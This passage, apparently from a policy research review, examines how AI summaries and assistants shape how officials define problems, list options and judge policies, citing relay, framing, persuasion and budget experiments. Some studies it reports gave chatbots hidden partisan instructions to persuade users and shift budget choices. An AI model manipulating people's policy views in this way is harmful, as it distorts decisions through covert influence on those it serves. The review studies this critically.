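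Another experiment used ten versions of a text about artificial sweeteners, ranging from very doubtful to absolutely certain. After models had relayed them 100 times, all ten expressed much the same moderate confidence. On a ten-point scale of assertiveness, the gap between the most and least certain versions shrank from 4.81 points to 0.60. If the same happened to policy evidence, a minister could not tell a well-established finding from a guess.

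The researchers also relayed a text that gave three perspectives on how organisations should handle personal data. On average, fewer than one of the three survived, as measured by whether the final text kept enough of the relevant keywords. All the texts acknowledged trade-offs at the start of the relay, but only 59 percent still did at the end. Phrases such as "one perspective emphasizes" were replaced by talk of frameworks, pillars and principles. The texts rarely took a side, but a minister who reads that a reform has a "trust dimension" doesn't learn who will object to it.

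### Competing definitions of a housing problem

The experiment closest to problem definition started with two texts that each contained four frames. One text was about allowing apartment buildings in neighbourhoods reserved for single-family homes. Its frames in favour were affordability and environmental benefits, and those against were neighbourhood character and local democracy. The other text was about whether a university should host a controversial speaker. Its frames in favour were free speech and educational value, and those against were physical safety and the university's reputation.

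Ghafouri and Ferrara classed two frames in each text as strong and two as weak, following Chong and Druckman's work on competing frames. The strong frames were affordability, neighbourhood character, free speech and safety. The researchers listed eight words or phrases for each frame and measured what share remained after 100 relays. About two of the eight remained for strong frames (25 percent) and about one for weak frames (14 percent). The gap was 7.5 percentage points in the housing text and 13.3 in the text about the speaker. Frames in favour survived about as well as frames against (19 and 20 percent).

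Much of the difference came from putting the frames in the same text. The environmental frame kept 34 percent of its phrases when it appeared alone, but 14 percent when it shared a text with the other three. The reputation frame fell from 38 to 15 percent, safety stayed almost level, and free speech rose from 18 to 27 percent. On average, the weak frames lost 15 percentage points when they shared a text and the strong ones lost 3, but with only eight frames this difference was not statistically significant.

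Ghafouri and Ferrara describe the chain as a filter for quality rather than ideology. "Quality" overstates it, because in Chong and Druckman's work a strong frame is one that comes readily to mind and seems relevant. Such a filter would favour the definitions a minister is most likely to know already. Ghafouri and Ferrara also checked the frames' strength with another language model instead of asking people. They measured losses by counting set phrases, so a good paraphrase would count as a loss.

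### What readers noticed

For each type of text, about 200 people read either the originals or versions that had been through 100 relays and the final step. Readers of the original library story answered 81 percent of the factual questions correctly, while readers of the relayed version answered 42 percent correctly. Only 1 percent of the second group could identify the councilman who had voted against the project. The lower scores mainly reflect details missing from the 50-word relayed version, rather than failures of memory. The two groups' support for the project did not differ significantly.

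Readers found the relayed texts about sweeteners more credible than the originals. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the doubtful text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the assertive one. The researchers had written the originals to sound unusually doubtful or certain, so some of the gain may come from more natural prose. But readers rated the relayed library story as less informative, and their agreement that the text about the speaker was fair to both sides fell from 6.46 to 4.46 out of 7.

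Support for hosting the speaker fell only slightly, from 4.84 to 4.71, but people who read the relayed text rated safety as more important. This looks more like an agenda effect than a persuasion effect, although everyone had been told what the decision was.

### From 100 relays to three or four

The charity's response is summarised three or four times, not 100, and the people who handle it between summaries know the subject, can open the original and can tell the assistant to keep caveats. Ghafouri and Ferrara, by contrast, used one model and one instruction throughout. They didn't test chains of human summarisers, so their experiment can't show whether officials, who also have to leave things out of a one-page brief, would have kept more.

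The first few relays are therefore more informative than the last eighty. Most of the loss came early, with two-thirds of the details in the library story gone within 20 relays. Half of the hedges and half of the claims disappeared after a single relay, and half of the quotations and half of the percentages within three. If half of the remaining hedges disappeared at every relay, one in eight would be left after three. This is a rough upper estimate of the loss, which slowed later in the chains. The figures still suggest that a warning about a small sample could easily disappear between the analyst's summary and the minister's brief, while the name of the city would almost certainly survive.

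Government offices also pass text from machines to human readers. In chains that started with an anxious post about moving for a new job, anxiety was still the main emotion in 96 percent of texts after 100 relays. After one instruction to share the text with a human reader, that share fell to 27 percent, and more than half of the texts had become hopeful. In chains that started with an angry post, the share of texts that were mainly angry fell from 94 to 59 percent. A consultation summary written for a minister might soften letters from frightened tenants in the same way, though nobody has tested that.

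### Slant and tone in single summaries

In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 news interviews and 1,000 product reviews in one step. They measured framing only by whether another model labelled the text positive, neutral or negative. By that measure, the framing changed in 21.86 percent of cases. In the interviews, most changes were from negative to neutral or the reverse, so the summaries did not simply become more positive.

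Alessa and colleagues also found that about 6 percent of summaries were clearly closer to the first third of the source than to the middle. A charity that opens with its history and gets to benefit payments on page two would have reason to worry that a summary might neglect the payments. The models, which included GPT-3.5 and versions of Llama 3, were small or old even when they were tested, so the percentages apply to an earlier generation of models.

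A much larger audit of current products had more favourable results. In *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*, Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) collected 41,331 summaries of 13,777 American news articles from the AI features in Chrome, Edge and Perplexity's Comet. About 31 percent of politically slanted articles got a more neutral summary, while 2.6 percent of neutral articles got a slanted one. Of the articles that expressed anger, 56 percent got a less angry summary.

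Edge's summaries toned down 53 percent of right-leaning articles but 34 percent of left-leaning ones. Across the three browsers, summaries moderated 41 percent of articles that favoured Republicans and 23 percent of those that criticised them. Xia and colleagues suggest that this may reflect how journalists express the two stances rather than a bias in the tools.

They also found that the source article supported 82.8 percent of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5 percent. The remaining 14.7 percent contained information, often added context, that the article neither supported nor contradicted. Such additions may help a newspaper reader, but in a consultation summary they could attribute to respondents a point that none of them made.

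The audit is good evidence that summaries don't generally make political material more partisan. This is consistent with the relay experiment, in which frames for and against a policy survived about equally. Neither result shows that summaries keep every problem definition. A summary of the 400 responses could be calm, accurate and fair to both parties and still never mention benefit payments. It is also unclear whether losing the anger is an improvement, since officials may need to know how strongly people object.

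### Four ways of reading 63 UN documents

When an analyst has too many documents to read, someone has to decide how software will group them. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) presents a comparison by Cambridge researchers Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle, who applied four methods to the same 63 United Nations texts about AI. The task was thematic analysis, in which an analyst attaches short labels, called codes, to passages and then groups the codes into themes.

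| Method | What it produced | Main trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Five human experts | Close readings, including unstated assumptions | Deepest, but slow |
| Statistical topic model, which finds words that occur together | 14 rough topics | Cheap, but no quotations to check |
| Custom version of GPT-4 with a written protocol | 713 codes with quotations, from which the researchers built 12 themes | Broad and checkable, but it followed instructions unevenly |
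| Script that sent each document to a GPT model | 473 codes with quotations; 57 overlapping themes, later 9 | Automatic, apart from the set-up and the merging of themes |

All four methods found the same core subjects, such as human rights, security and ethics. They differed in how finely they divided the material and in how much of it a reader could check. More codes don't necessarily make a better analysis, and there is no definitive list of themes in the 63 documents to compare the results against.

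Turobov and Coyle therefore found no technical criterion for choosing a method. The experts read most deeply, the topic model cost least, and the two GPT methods could handle many documents and supply quotations. But both GPT methods sent the documents to an outside company, which some institutions' data rules forbid. Even if the models improve, each institution will still have to decide how much speed, cost, depth and control matter to it. A technical test could still rule out a method that invents quotations.

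The script is the clearest example of how such a choice can define a problem. It produced 57 themes because it processed each document separately, and the researchers wrote the rules for merging the themes into nine. According to Leam, whoever writes those rules "decides which themes exist". In the rough sleeping consultation, one rule might merge late payments, rent arrears and low wages into "financial hardship", which could lead officials to cheaper housing as easily as to the benefits agency. Another rule might keep late payments separate, and both groupings would be accurate.

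The instructions for the first pass also affect the themes. The protocol behind the custom GPT in *Using ChatGPT for Thematic Analysis* (2024) ended with an instruction to look specifically for developments in AI. That made sense for those documents, but a ministry that told its assistant to look specifically for housing issues would find many of them.

### Trade-offs hidden in a fluent draft

The Institute for Government focuses on the next stage, when an official turns evidence into a submission. Evidence rarely points in one direction, so officials weigh competing claims, and senior colleagues and ministers question how they reached their view. A first draft written by an assistant may implicitly favour some political principles over others. An official who doesn't look for this can end up recommending something that conflicts with the minister's values.

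A draft might recommend spending the whole rough sleeping budget on people already on the street, because they are in the most danger. That puts urgent need ahead of prevention. A minister might well agree, but if the draft lists only the benefits of hostels, she can't tell from it that she is making this choice.

Human drafters hide trade-offs as well, and the Institute for Government compares checking an assistant's work to checking another official's. But an official who has worked through the evidence herself usually knows what she left out and can tell a minister who asks, while someone who has only polished a draft may not. The paper also points out that junior officials have traditionally built their expertise by gathering and summarising evidence. If assistants take over that work, fewer officials may know enough to notice a missing option.

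The paper bases this argument on how government works and reports no measurements of real submissions. The nearest experimental result is for the relayed text on personal data, in which acknowledgement of trade-offs fell from 100 to 59 percent. To test the argument directly, researchers would need to compare the number of trade-offs in submissions that officials drafted with and without an assistant.

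### Agreement among officials who ask similar models

When three departments give a minister the same diagnosis, she should trust it more only if they reached it separately, though she will probably trust it more either way. Suppose the main cause of rough sleeping in a city is either rents or addiction, both equally likely at first, and any one adviser identifies the right cause 70 percent of the time. If three independent advisers all say rents, the odds in favour are (0.7/0.3)³, or about 13 to 1, which is a probability of 93 percent. If all three repeated one answer from an assistant that is also right 70 percent of the time, the probability is still 70 percent, even though the briefs might look identical in both cases.

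How often this could happen depends partly on how alike the models are. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) gave its name to the claim that different models give much the same answers to open-ended questions. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (2026) reports the same pattern in every language it tested, and that different models' answers were more alike than different people's. Average similarity was 0.857 between repeated answers from one model and 0.750 between answers from different models, so switching models adds more variety than asking the same one again.

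*How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) disputes the measurement. The 2025 paper treated two answers as converging if their similarity score exceeded 0.8. But 20 to 32 percent of pairs that answered the same question with different ideas also exceeded 0.8. Two answers about rough sleeping will share many words even if one blames rents and the other addiction. Pairs in the original data still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as the pairs with different ideas, so the critique leaves open whether the models think alike. It also found that changing the prompt reliably made answers more varied.

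Results from other tasks suggest convergence but don't establish it for policy. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) found that separate sessions with a model produced less varied product ideas than separate people did, although combining two prompting strategies reversed this. The audits of default answers described earlier found that models often gave answers on the same side of political issues but could differ on what a document was about.

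Asking several AI agents to debate a problem may not help if they start from the same view. *The Deliberative Deficit* (2026) warns that when agents agree, they may only have "aligned positions that were never meaningfully apart".

All these studies measure models, but officials add their own knowledge, questions and politics. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* cites the closest evidence on professionals, an analysis of 41 million research papers that linked AI tools to higher productivity for individual scientists but a narrower range of topics across science. Nobody appears to have compared the briefs of government departments that share one assistant with those of departments that use several or none.

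## Effects on the options people consider

Individuals are easier to compare than whole departments. Researchers can give an assistant to some people and not to others, set everyone the same problem, and compare their answers. To detect an agenda effect, they have to let people write their own answers instead of choosing from a list. A few experiments have done this, though none with officials choosing a policy.

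### More options, less strategic focus

The most direct test is a randomised trial with 305 MBA students, reported in *More Ideas, Less Strategic Focus*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD. Students who had a language model's help came up with more alternatives. They also showed less "strategic focus" if they began using the model while working out what the problem was, but not if they used it only to generate and judge ideas.

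*LLMs in Strategic Decision Making* (Kim, Lin and Wu, 2024) appears to be the registered plan for this trial. Each student would read a short case about a company with falling profits, identify the causes, list every strategic option and choose the best one. A third would work alone, a third would use a model for the options only, and a third would use it for both the causes and the options.

The working paper's abstract doesn't define strategic focus or give the size of the drop. The closest measure in the registered plan is the number and share of options that are strategic rather than operational. For a council, moving money from hostels to rent support would be a strategic option, and keeping the hostels open later would be an operational one. Two coders who don't know which group a student was in would classify the options and record whether they were mutually exclusive and whether they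 kept the company on its current course.

If that is what the researchers measured, a loss of focus could describe two very different lists. The numbers here are invented.

| List | Strategic options | Operational options | Strategic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without an assistant | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Longer, with the same strategic options | 3 | 5 | 38% |
| Longer, with fewer strategic options | 1 | 7 | 13% |

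An official with the second list has lost nothing, but she has to pick out the three large choices from eight items. With the third, she has lost two changes of course and gained six small improvements. The extra length doesn't show in either case that she searched more widely for a new direction. The INSEAD result is therefore better evidence of a scattered list than of a wider search. The list narrowed in the way that matters most only if the number of strategic options fell along with their share.

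If the trial followed the plan, students who had the model's help with the causes also had its help with the options, so the loss of focus could come from using the model early or simply from using it more. The sessions were planned for February 2024, so the students would have used a much older model than officials have now.

### Policy experts with a ready-made list

*The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) studied four policy experts, whose work is closer to government work than a business school case is. The experts had to find the main topics in interviews with people who influence AI policy in India, a task much like analysing consultation responses. The study used GPT-4, so the result is now historical.

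Two experts worked from the transcripts alone. One found 14 topics and the other 21, and they merged these into a list of 27. The other two experts also received 22 topics from GPT-4, with the matching passages marked. They found 14 and 12 topics and agreed on a list of 12. They mostly grouped or deleted the model's topics instead of adding their own.

The gap between 27 and 12 probably overstates the model's effect. With only two people on each side, one pair may have preferred broader categories, and the shorter list came from experts who had started with 22 topics. The topics the model missed are more revealing. All four experts eventually agreed on a list of 20, and GPT-4 had not covered five of them in any form: civil society advocacy, transportation, policy institutions, policing and surveillance, and academia.

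Choi and colleagues say these topics appeared rarely, but civil society advocacy had 16.4 percent coverage in the first set of interviews. Policing and surveillance had only 6 percent, yet the experts insisted on keeping it. An official who relied on the model's list might not have asked how the police would use the technology.

In a second task, each expert used the agreed topics to label the paragraphs of two more interviews, one with the model's labels already in place and one without. The existing labels more than doubled the experts' speed, from 96 to 225 words a minute. They also raised the experts' chance-corrected agreement with the model from 43.9 to 71.5 percent, with an increase for all four experts.

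Choi and colleagues conclude that the suggestions anchored the experts: the first labels they saw pulled their own judgement towards the model's. The suggestions clearly changed which labels the experts chose. But several labels could reasonably fit the same paragraph, so an expert who accepted a suggestion had not necessarily made a mistake, and may have noticed a topic she would otherwise have missed. Including some deliberately wrong suggestions would have helped to distinguish anchoring from good advice.

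### Designers looking for another definition

An official could also use an assistant to rethink her first definition of a problem. Designers call this reframing. In a standard example, office workers complain that the lifts are too slow, but making the lifts faster would be unsafe. A designer who redefines the problem as a frustrating wait can improve the waiting area instead.

*No Evidence for LLMs Being Useful in Problem Reframing* (Shin, Polyanskaya and colleagues, 2025) tested whether GPT-4o helps people reframe problems. The 280 participants had design experience, most of them more than three years. Each person wrote two new definitions of an everyday problem, such as how a growing office could keep its tradition of eating lunch together. Some worked alone. The others pressed a button for ready-made definitions, chatted freely with the model, or followed a nine-step method in which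 the model also suggested people affected by the problem and themes behind it.

Fifteen designers with a good understanding of reframing then rated the novelty and usefulness of each participant's preferred definition. The ratings did not differ significantly between people who had used the model and people who had not. They also did not differ notably among the three ways of using it. Of the 218 people who had used the model, 93 reported difficulty building on its ideas, most often because the ideas weren't new. One participant said that the model didn't understand why the shared lunches mattered.

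The model seems to have helped participants more if they scored well on a short reframing quiz that Shin and colleagues gave everyone before the task. Among participants who used the model, high scorers wrote more novel definitions than low scorers, while among those who worked alone, the quality of definitions differed little by score. A generalist who is new to a subject may therefore benefit least from asking the model for another definition, despite needing one most.

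The experiment could reliably detect only medium or large effects. Shin and colleagues also excluded people who had access to the model but didn't use it, which makes the groups slightly less comparable. A greater limitation for policy work is that they judged only one definition per person. An unoriginal second definition can still help an official if it adds treatment places to a list of options that had only rent support.

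### Judging ideas instead of producing them

*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examined how an AI assistant's suggestions enter a text while someone is writing it. Participants wrote about whether social media is good for society. Whenever they paused for about two seconds, an assistant based on GPT-3 proposed a continuation. The researchers gave the assistant a strong opinion, either for or against social media, to make its influence easier to see. They interviewed 19 writers while replaying their sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions.

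Writers often had not finished forming an idea when an AI suggestion appeared. They read it, decided whether they agreed and then developed it. Bhat and colleagues call this "reactive writing", because people spend their effort judging ideas instead of producing them. The writers still felt in full control, since they could reject or edit anything.

Officials can easily agree with a sentence an assistant writes, even when it draws them away from another option. An official who reads that homelessness services should coordinate better will probably agree, and may then write a paragraph about coordination instead of the one she was about to start on late benefit payments. She has not rejected anything, so she has no reason to feel that the assistant influenced her.

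The topics of the assistant's suggestions strongly predicted the topics of the finished essays, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Bhat and colleagues describe this as a form of agenda setting. Part of the link could run the other way, because the assistant based its suggestions on what people had already typed, so a writer starting to write about online bullying would probably have received suggestions about it. A chatbot interrupts less than this assistant did, since an official has to think of a question before she gets an answer.

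### Anchoring, saved effort or useful information

The INSEAD paper proposes that help with formulation creates "cognitive anchors that bind subsequent search". In the classic experiments on anchoring, a number pulls people's later estimates towards it. Here the anchor would be a description of the problem. Suppose an assistant tells an official that rough sleeping results from high rents, a shortage of hostels and poor coordination. She sorts what she knows under those three headings and looks for remedies under each. She has also read about late benefit payments, but they don't fit any of the headings, so she doesn't look for a remedy for them.

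Anchoring would explain why the timing of help matters, since someone who defines the problem before opening the assistant already has her own headings. It also fits Thibodeau and Boroditsky's finding that a crime metaphor influenced readers when it appeared at the start of a report but not at the end. The trial's results suggest anchoring, but the INSEAD researchers inferred this explanation from those results and did not test it.

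Two processes other than framing could produce similar lists. People may stop searching to save effort once the assistant has given them enough to hand in. Or the assistant may have told them something true and relevant, in which case they would be right to change their lists. Researchers could separate the three explanations by giving everyone the same facts and varying only the assistant's description of the problem. In a second round, they could offer participants more time and a payment for each additional kind of option.

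| Process | Same facts, different descriptions | More time and a payment |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Lists follow the description | New options stay close to the description |
| Saved effort | Lists follow the description | Lists become more alike |
| Useful information | Lists are much the same | Lists stay much the same |

None of the studies did this, and their results suggest a mixture of saved effort and anchoring. The policy experts worked twice as fast, which suggests saved effort, as does a comment from a designer in Shin and colleagues' study, who "didn't have to think very hard since the AI did everything". The INSEAD comparison is better evidence for anchoring, because both groups with a model could save effort on the options, but only the group that also had help with formulation lost focus.

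Anchors can also come from people and documents. *Microfoundations of Problem Solving* points out that individuals' initial problem definitions strongly affect which problems their organisations solve. Without an assistant, an official might start from last year's strategy or the first colleague she speaks to. A fair comparison would set the assistant against those starting points, but none of the experiments included them.

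### Options an official would not have found

People are not especially good at defining problems by themselves. According to Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, this is partly because people can consider only a few possibilities at once, impose limits that nobody asked for, look for evidence that confirms what they already think, and turn to solutions too early. Sabbah and Li argue that language models can widen the search and offer alternative definitions. Their paper is conceptual, but the number of options did rise in the INSEAD trial, and an official who has never heard of Housing First could easily learn about it from a chatbot.

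Evidence from a real workplace supports them. The Strategy Science Conference's *Strategy Science 2026 Session Program* (2026) summarises a study by Moshe Barach and colleagues of about 210,000 CT scan reports at a research hospital. With AI, junior radiologists identified more distinct diagnostic topics. Senior radiologists kept those topics in their final reports, so the additions seem to have been useful. But the seniors' analysis and recommendations departed further from the juniors' drafts, which suggests they had more to correct. Barach and colleagues conclude that AI moves some of the work from finding things to checking them.

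A junior official in a ministry who uses an AI assistant might likewise find options that her director is glad to see, along with several that the director has to remove. This works only if the director has time to check the list, and even then the director has nothing as definite as a scan to check it against.

A large classroom trial also found no sign that an assistant narrows people's ideas. Asirvatham and Betti describe an experiment in which 1,053 first-year business students had access to ChatGPT, training in causal reasoning, both, or neither. Neither ChatGPT nor the training harmed any of the outcomes, which included the number and diversity of ideas. Bocconi, the Italian university that ran the trial with OpenAI, says the task was to get more alumni to know about and use its merchandise.

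The problem was already defined in that task, so the students were more like the INSEAD students who used a model only to generate and judge ideas, and who kept their strategic focus. Together, the two trials suggest that using an assistant to generate options is fairly safe once someone has defined the problem, but that using it to define the problem is riskier. Only the INSEAD trial supports the second point.

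AI assistants can give each official more options to consider and still reduce the variety of options across a department. Knowledge at Wharton's *Does AI Limit Our Creativity* describes research in which ChatGPT users produced similar ideas, partly because they had typed similar prompts. Ten officials could likewise each add the same three options to their lists.

A different list also does not necessarily lead to a better decision. In *AI-Augmented Strategic Decision-Making Under Time Constraints*, 348 people judged which of two start-ups would do better. Using a language model significantly changed how they represented the problem. The researchers assessed this by how many kinds of factor people considered, how much detail they gave on each kind, and how similar their representations were to other people's. Using the model did not significantly change how well people predicted the outcome.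 Those who used it experienced more information overload and felt less ownership of the analysis.

An assistant can displace options that a person would have thought of without it, and counting options does not reveal this. Suppose an official working alone would have listed four options. With an assistant she lists eight, but only three of the original four are among them. A researcher who counts options will record a gain of four. But if the official would have chosen the missing option, say rent support, using the assistant has changed her recommendation, possibly for the worse. Researchers can estimate such losses only by comparing the options on assisted lists with those listed by similar people who worked alone.

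### How far these people stand in for officials

Like officials, the MBA students had to define an unfamiliar problem and list responses to it. But the students had no stake in the company and would not have to defend the list to anyone. Officials usually know their field, have colleagues who will object to an omission, and work within laws and budgets that rule some options out. Those differences should make an assistant's effect on officials smaller, though time pressure and unfamiliar subjects could make it larger.

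The designers had relevant experience, but they worked on small, uncontested problems such as an office lunch, where a new definition doesn't move money from one department to another. The writers in Bhat and colleagues' study were members of the public giving an opinion, with an assistant designed to push them in one direction. Their sessions are good evidence of how suggestions can displace a person's own ideas, but a poor guide to how often this happens to someone drafting a submission.

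Choi and colleagues' policy experts are the closest match to ministry staff in knowledge, but there were only four of them, and they labelled topics without proposing any action. The radiologists worked in a real hierarchy where seniors check juniors' drafts, as in a ministry, but they were describing scans, not choosing between remedies.

These differences limit how far the results apply, but the results are still relevant because Banuri and colleagues found that framing affects professionals too. None of these experiments measures how much an official's knowledge would protect her from the effects of a missing option.

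### The missing experiment

A trial on officials could follow the plan Kim and colleagues registered, with a public problem in place of the company. Each official would read the same file on rough sleeping in an invented city, with evidence about rents, addiction, policing and benefit payments, then define the problem, list the options and recommend one. A panel of specialists would list all the plausible options beforehand, so the researchers could identify omissions as well as count additions.

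Such a trial would need at least five groups. One would work without an assistant, one would use it only for the options, one only for the problem statement, and one for both. The third group would fill the gap in the INSEAD design. The fifth group would start from a problem statement written by a colleague, to show whether an assistant anchors people more than an ordinary briefing does. The researchers could also randomly vary which cause the assistant stresses, to test whether a particular definition of the problem matters.

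After handing in their lists, all the officials would see the specialists' full list and rank the options on it. If officials in the assistant groups left out rent support more often than those who worked alone, but ranked it just as highly, the assistant had an agenda effect. If they listed rent support but then ranked it lower than those who worked alone did, the assistant had a persuasion effect.

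The required sample size is manageable. Suppose 60 percent of officials working alone would list rent support, and the researchers want to detect a fall to 45 percent. With the usual 5 percent risk of a false alarm and 80 percent chance of detecting a real fall, they would need about 170 officials per group, or 850 in all. Banuri and colleagues had responses from more than three times as many. A government introducing a new assistant in stages could also choose at random which teams get it first, then compare the options in real submissions from teams with and without it.

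## Effects on policy opinions and budget choices

Far more experiments have tested whether AI changes people's opinions of a policy than whether it changes the options they list. Typically, people rate a policy or divide a budget after reading a model's text or chatting with it. Because the researchers set the choices in advance, the results are mainly about persuasion. The experiments also differ in how much they reveal about framing. Many researchers instructed the model to persuade people, which an AI assistant used by an official isn't normally instructed to do.

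### A conversation about defence spending

In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether framing alone can change a policy choice. They recruited 514 American adults and asked them to rate, on an eight-point scale, whether the country should cut or increase defence spending. Each person then exchanged at least six messages with one of three chatbots and gave a second rating. One bot favoured a cut, one favoured an increase and one stayed neutral. The analysis covers the 336 people who finished.

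The average rating fell by 0.44 points with the bot that favoured a cut and by 0.25 with the neutral bot, and rose by 0.18 with the bot that favoured an increase. The gap of 0.43 points between the pro-increase bot and the neutral one is about 0.4 standard deviations and statistically significant. The gap of 0.19 between the pro-cut bot and the neutral one is not statistically significant, although the paper's abstract implies that the pro-cut bot had an effect too. Without the neutral group for comparison, the pro-cut bot's effect would have seemed to be 0.44 points, more than twice as large.

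The experiment doesn't isolate framing as well as claimed. Both biased bots were instructed to "persuasively convince the user", while the neutral one was instructed to avoid persuading. Both biased bots also had to appeal to fiscal conservatism, one by talking about deficits and the other by defending essential spending, so they differed mainly in what they recommended. All three were supposed to use the same facts, but Wise and colleagues report that some liberals learned about the military's role in infrastructure and technology from the increase bot.

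Wise and colleagues also report a backfire effect, in which people hardened their position when a bot argued against their values. They count this effect in 32 of the 62 liberals who talked to the increase bot and 12 of the 35 conservatives who talked to the decrease bot, but the ratings give weaker support for it.

| Participants and bot | Lowered rating | Kept rating | Raised rating |
|---|---|---|---|
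| Liberals, increase bot | 7 (11%) | 32 (52%) | 23 (37%) |
| Liberals, neutral bot | 9 (13%) | 50 (74%) | 9 (13%) |
| Conservatives, decrease bot | 8 (23%) | 15 (43%) | 12 (34%) |
| Conservatives, neutral bot | 6 (17%) | 20 (57%) | 9 (26%) |

The 32 liberals kept their initial rating. Some were already at the bottom of the scale and could not go lower, but keeping a rating under pressure shows resistance to persuasion, which is different from moving the other way. Liberals were no more likely to lower their rating with the increase bot than with the neutral one, and nearly three times as likely to raise it. Among conservatives, the evidence for backfire is that three more people moved away from the bot's position than in the neutral group.

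About 35 percent of recruits are missing from the results because they lost their connection, sent too few messages or didn't finish the survey. If people who disliked a bot's message tended to quit, the bots would look more persuasive than they were. The final groups had 99, 122 and 115 members. Chance could easily explain those differences, but the groups could still have lost different kinds of people.

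The study also covers only one issue, on which many Americans have firm views. The bots had no significant effect on how much people wanted to spend on schools or the environment, even though the decrease bot suggested moving money to domestic services. Participants rated each area separately, so they never had to make the trade-offs a real budget requires.

### Summaries that select from the same facts

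A summary can frame an issue without recommending anything. Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 American adults a mock page of search results about raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Four of the twelve results on each page stressed benefits, four stressed harms and four were neutral. About four-fifths of the participants also saw a 100-word AI summary of those results, which covered only the benefits or only the harms. The summary added no new information, so it could influence people only through emphasis and repetition. This makes the study much closer to emphasis framing than the defence experiment was.

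Summaries of benefits made attitudes more favourable by 0.25 standard deviations, and summaries of harms made them less favourable by 0.27. Each shift was a little under 0.4 points on a six-point scale. For policy support, summaries of harms moved people's views on regulation by 0.23 standard deviations, while summaries of benefits moved them by only 0.04, which could be due to chance. The difference between these two effects wasn't statistically significant either, so it isn't clear that summaries of harms affect policy views more. Placing the summary at the top of the page instead of the middle strengthened its effect on attitudes but not on policy support.

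People can reasonably change their attitude toward something without changing their view on policy. Someone may decide that raw milk is unhealthy and still think that adults should be free to buy it. Similarly, a summary that stresses illness among rough sleepers might change how an official sees them but not her view of compulsory treatment.

Participants couldn't open the search results and answered the questions immediately afterwards. Some of the material was false, as the researchers told participants at the end. An accurate but one-sided summary might have a different effect.

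Xu and colleagues told the model which side to stress. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of summaries written without that instruction. They asked GPT-4o, in the role of a historian and teacher, to summarise two events in American history: the Seattle general strike of 1919 and the student protests of 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. They also had it write liberal and conservative versions. All the summaries were factually accurate. Each of the 1,912 participants read one type of AI summary or the Wikipedia text, then answered questions on related issues, such as whether strikes are appropriate.

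| Text | Average opinion (1 = extremely conservative, 5 = extremely liberal) | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summary is the best available test of incidental framing, meaning an emphasis that nobody asked for. It moved opinions half as far as the deliberately liberal version. This result is fragile, because Shu and colleagues found no significant effect of the default summary when they looked at liberals, moderates and conservatives separately, and a further analysis moderately supported there being no effect. Wikipedia also has its own emphasis, so the experiment measures the difference between two sources and can't show which one is neutral.

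Readers formed these opinions after reading about only two events. Shu and colleagues found that GPT-4o's default summaries of a wide range of similar events also had a liberal framing, but they didn't test those summaries on readers.

### Acting as mayor with a partisan adviser

The experiment that most resembles a government decision is less useful for isolating the effect of framing. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor. Participants divided spare funds between schools, welfare, public safety and services for veterans, sent their plan to a chatbot for comment, discussed the plan with it and then submitted a final version. The chatbot was GPT-3.5, which is now several generations old.

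The liberal bot had hidden instructions to respond as "a radical left US Democrat" who wanted more money for schools and welfare, and the conservative bot as a "radical right US Republican" who wanted more for public safety and veterans. A third bot had instructions to be neutral. The table shows the average change, in percentage points of the budget, among people whose bot took the opposing party's side. An asterisk marks changes that differ significantly from those of members of the same party who used the neutral bot.

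| Budget line | Democrats with the conservative bot | Republicans with the liberal bot |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | −5.7* | +5.0* |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6* |
| Veterans | +5.5* | −1.8 |

Both groups moved about 8.4 percent of the budget from the services their own party tends to favour to the other two services. The estimates are imprecise, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.4 to 9.0 points for the Democrats' cut to schools. But the direction is consistent, which contradicts the idea that people refuse to change their positions when an AI adviser's suggestions conflict with their politics.

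Fisher and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify what the bots had written. They found no significant difference in persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority, but large differences in which aspects of the budget the bots stressed. For example, the conservative bot talked more about security and the liberal one more about fairness. This is consistent with the bots having influenced participants through framing. However, the bots also had instructions about which services to favour, and 48 percent of participants asked for the bot's opinion on the budget. People may have followed the recommendation and paid little attention to the framing. Testing the effect of framing alone would require a bot that talks about security or fairness but never says where the money should go.

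In another task, the same people used the bots to learn about obscure topics, including zoning for multifamily housing and the Lacey Act, a wildlife protection law from 1900. The researchers expected liberals to support both. After talking to the neutral bot, both Democrats and Republicans became more favourable to these policies. The liberal bot moved them no further, but the conservative bot roughly quadrupled the odds of a more conservative shift compared with the neutral bot.

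The neutral bot's effect was unplanned. Fisher and colleagues suggest that Republicans had no cues from their party on such obscure topics and may have liked particular features, such as the Lacey Act's criminal penalties. The bot might also have described both policies favourably, or people may tend to like a policy more once they learn what it is for, whatever the source. The experiment had no group that read a standard reference text, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Still, an official who asks a neutral assistant about an unfamiliar law may form an opinion of it from the answer.

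### Suggestions that arrive while people write

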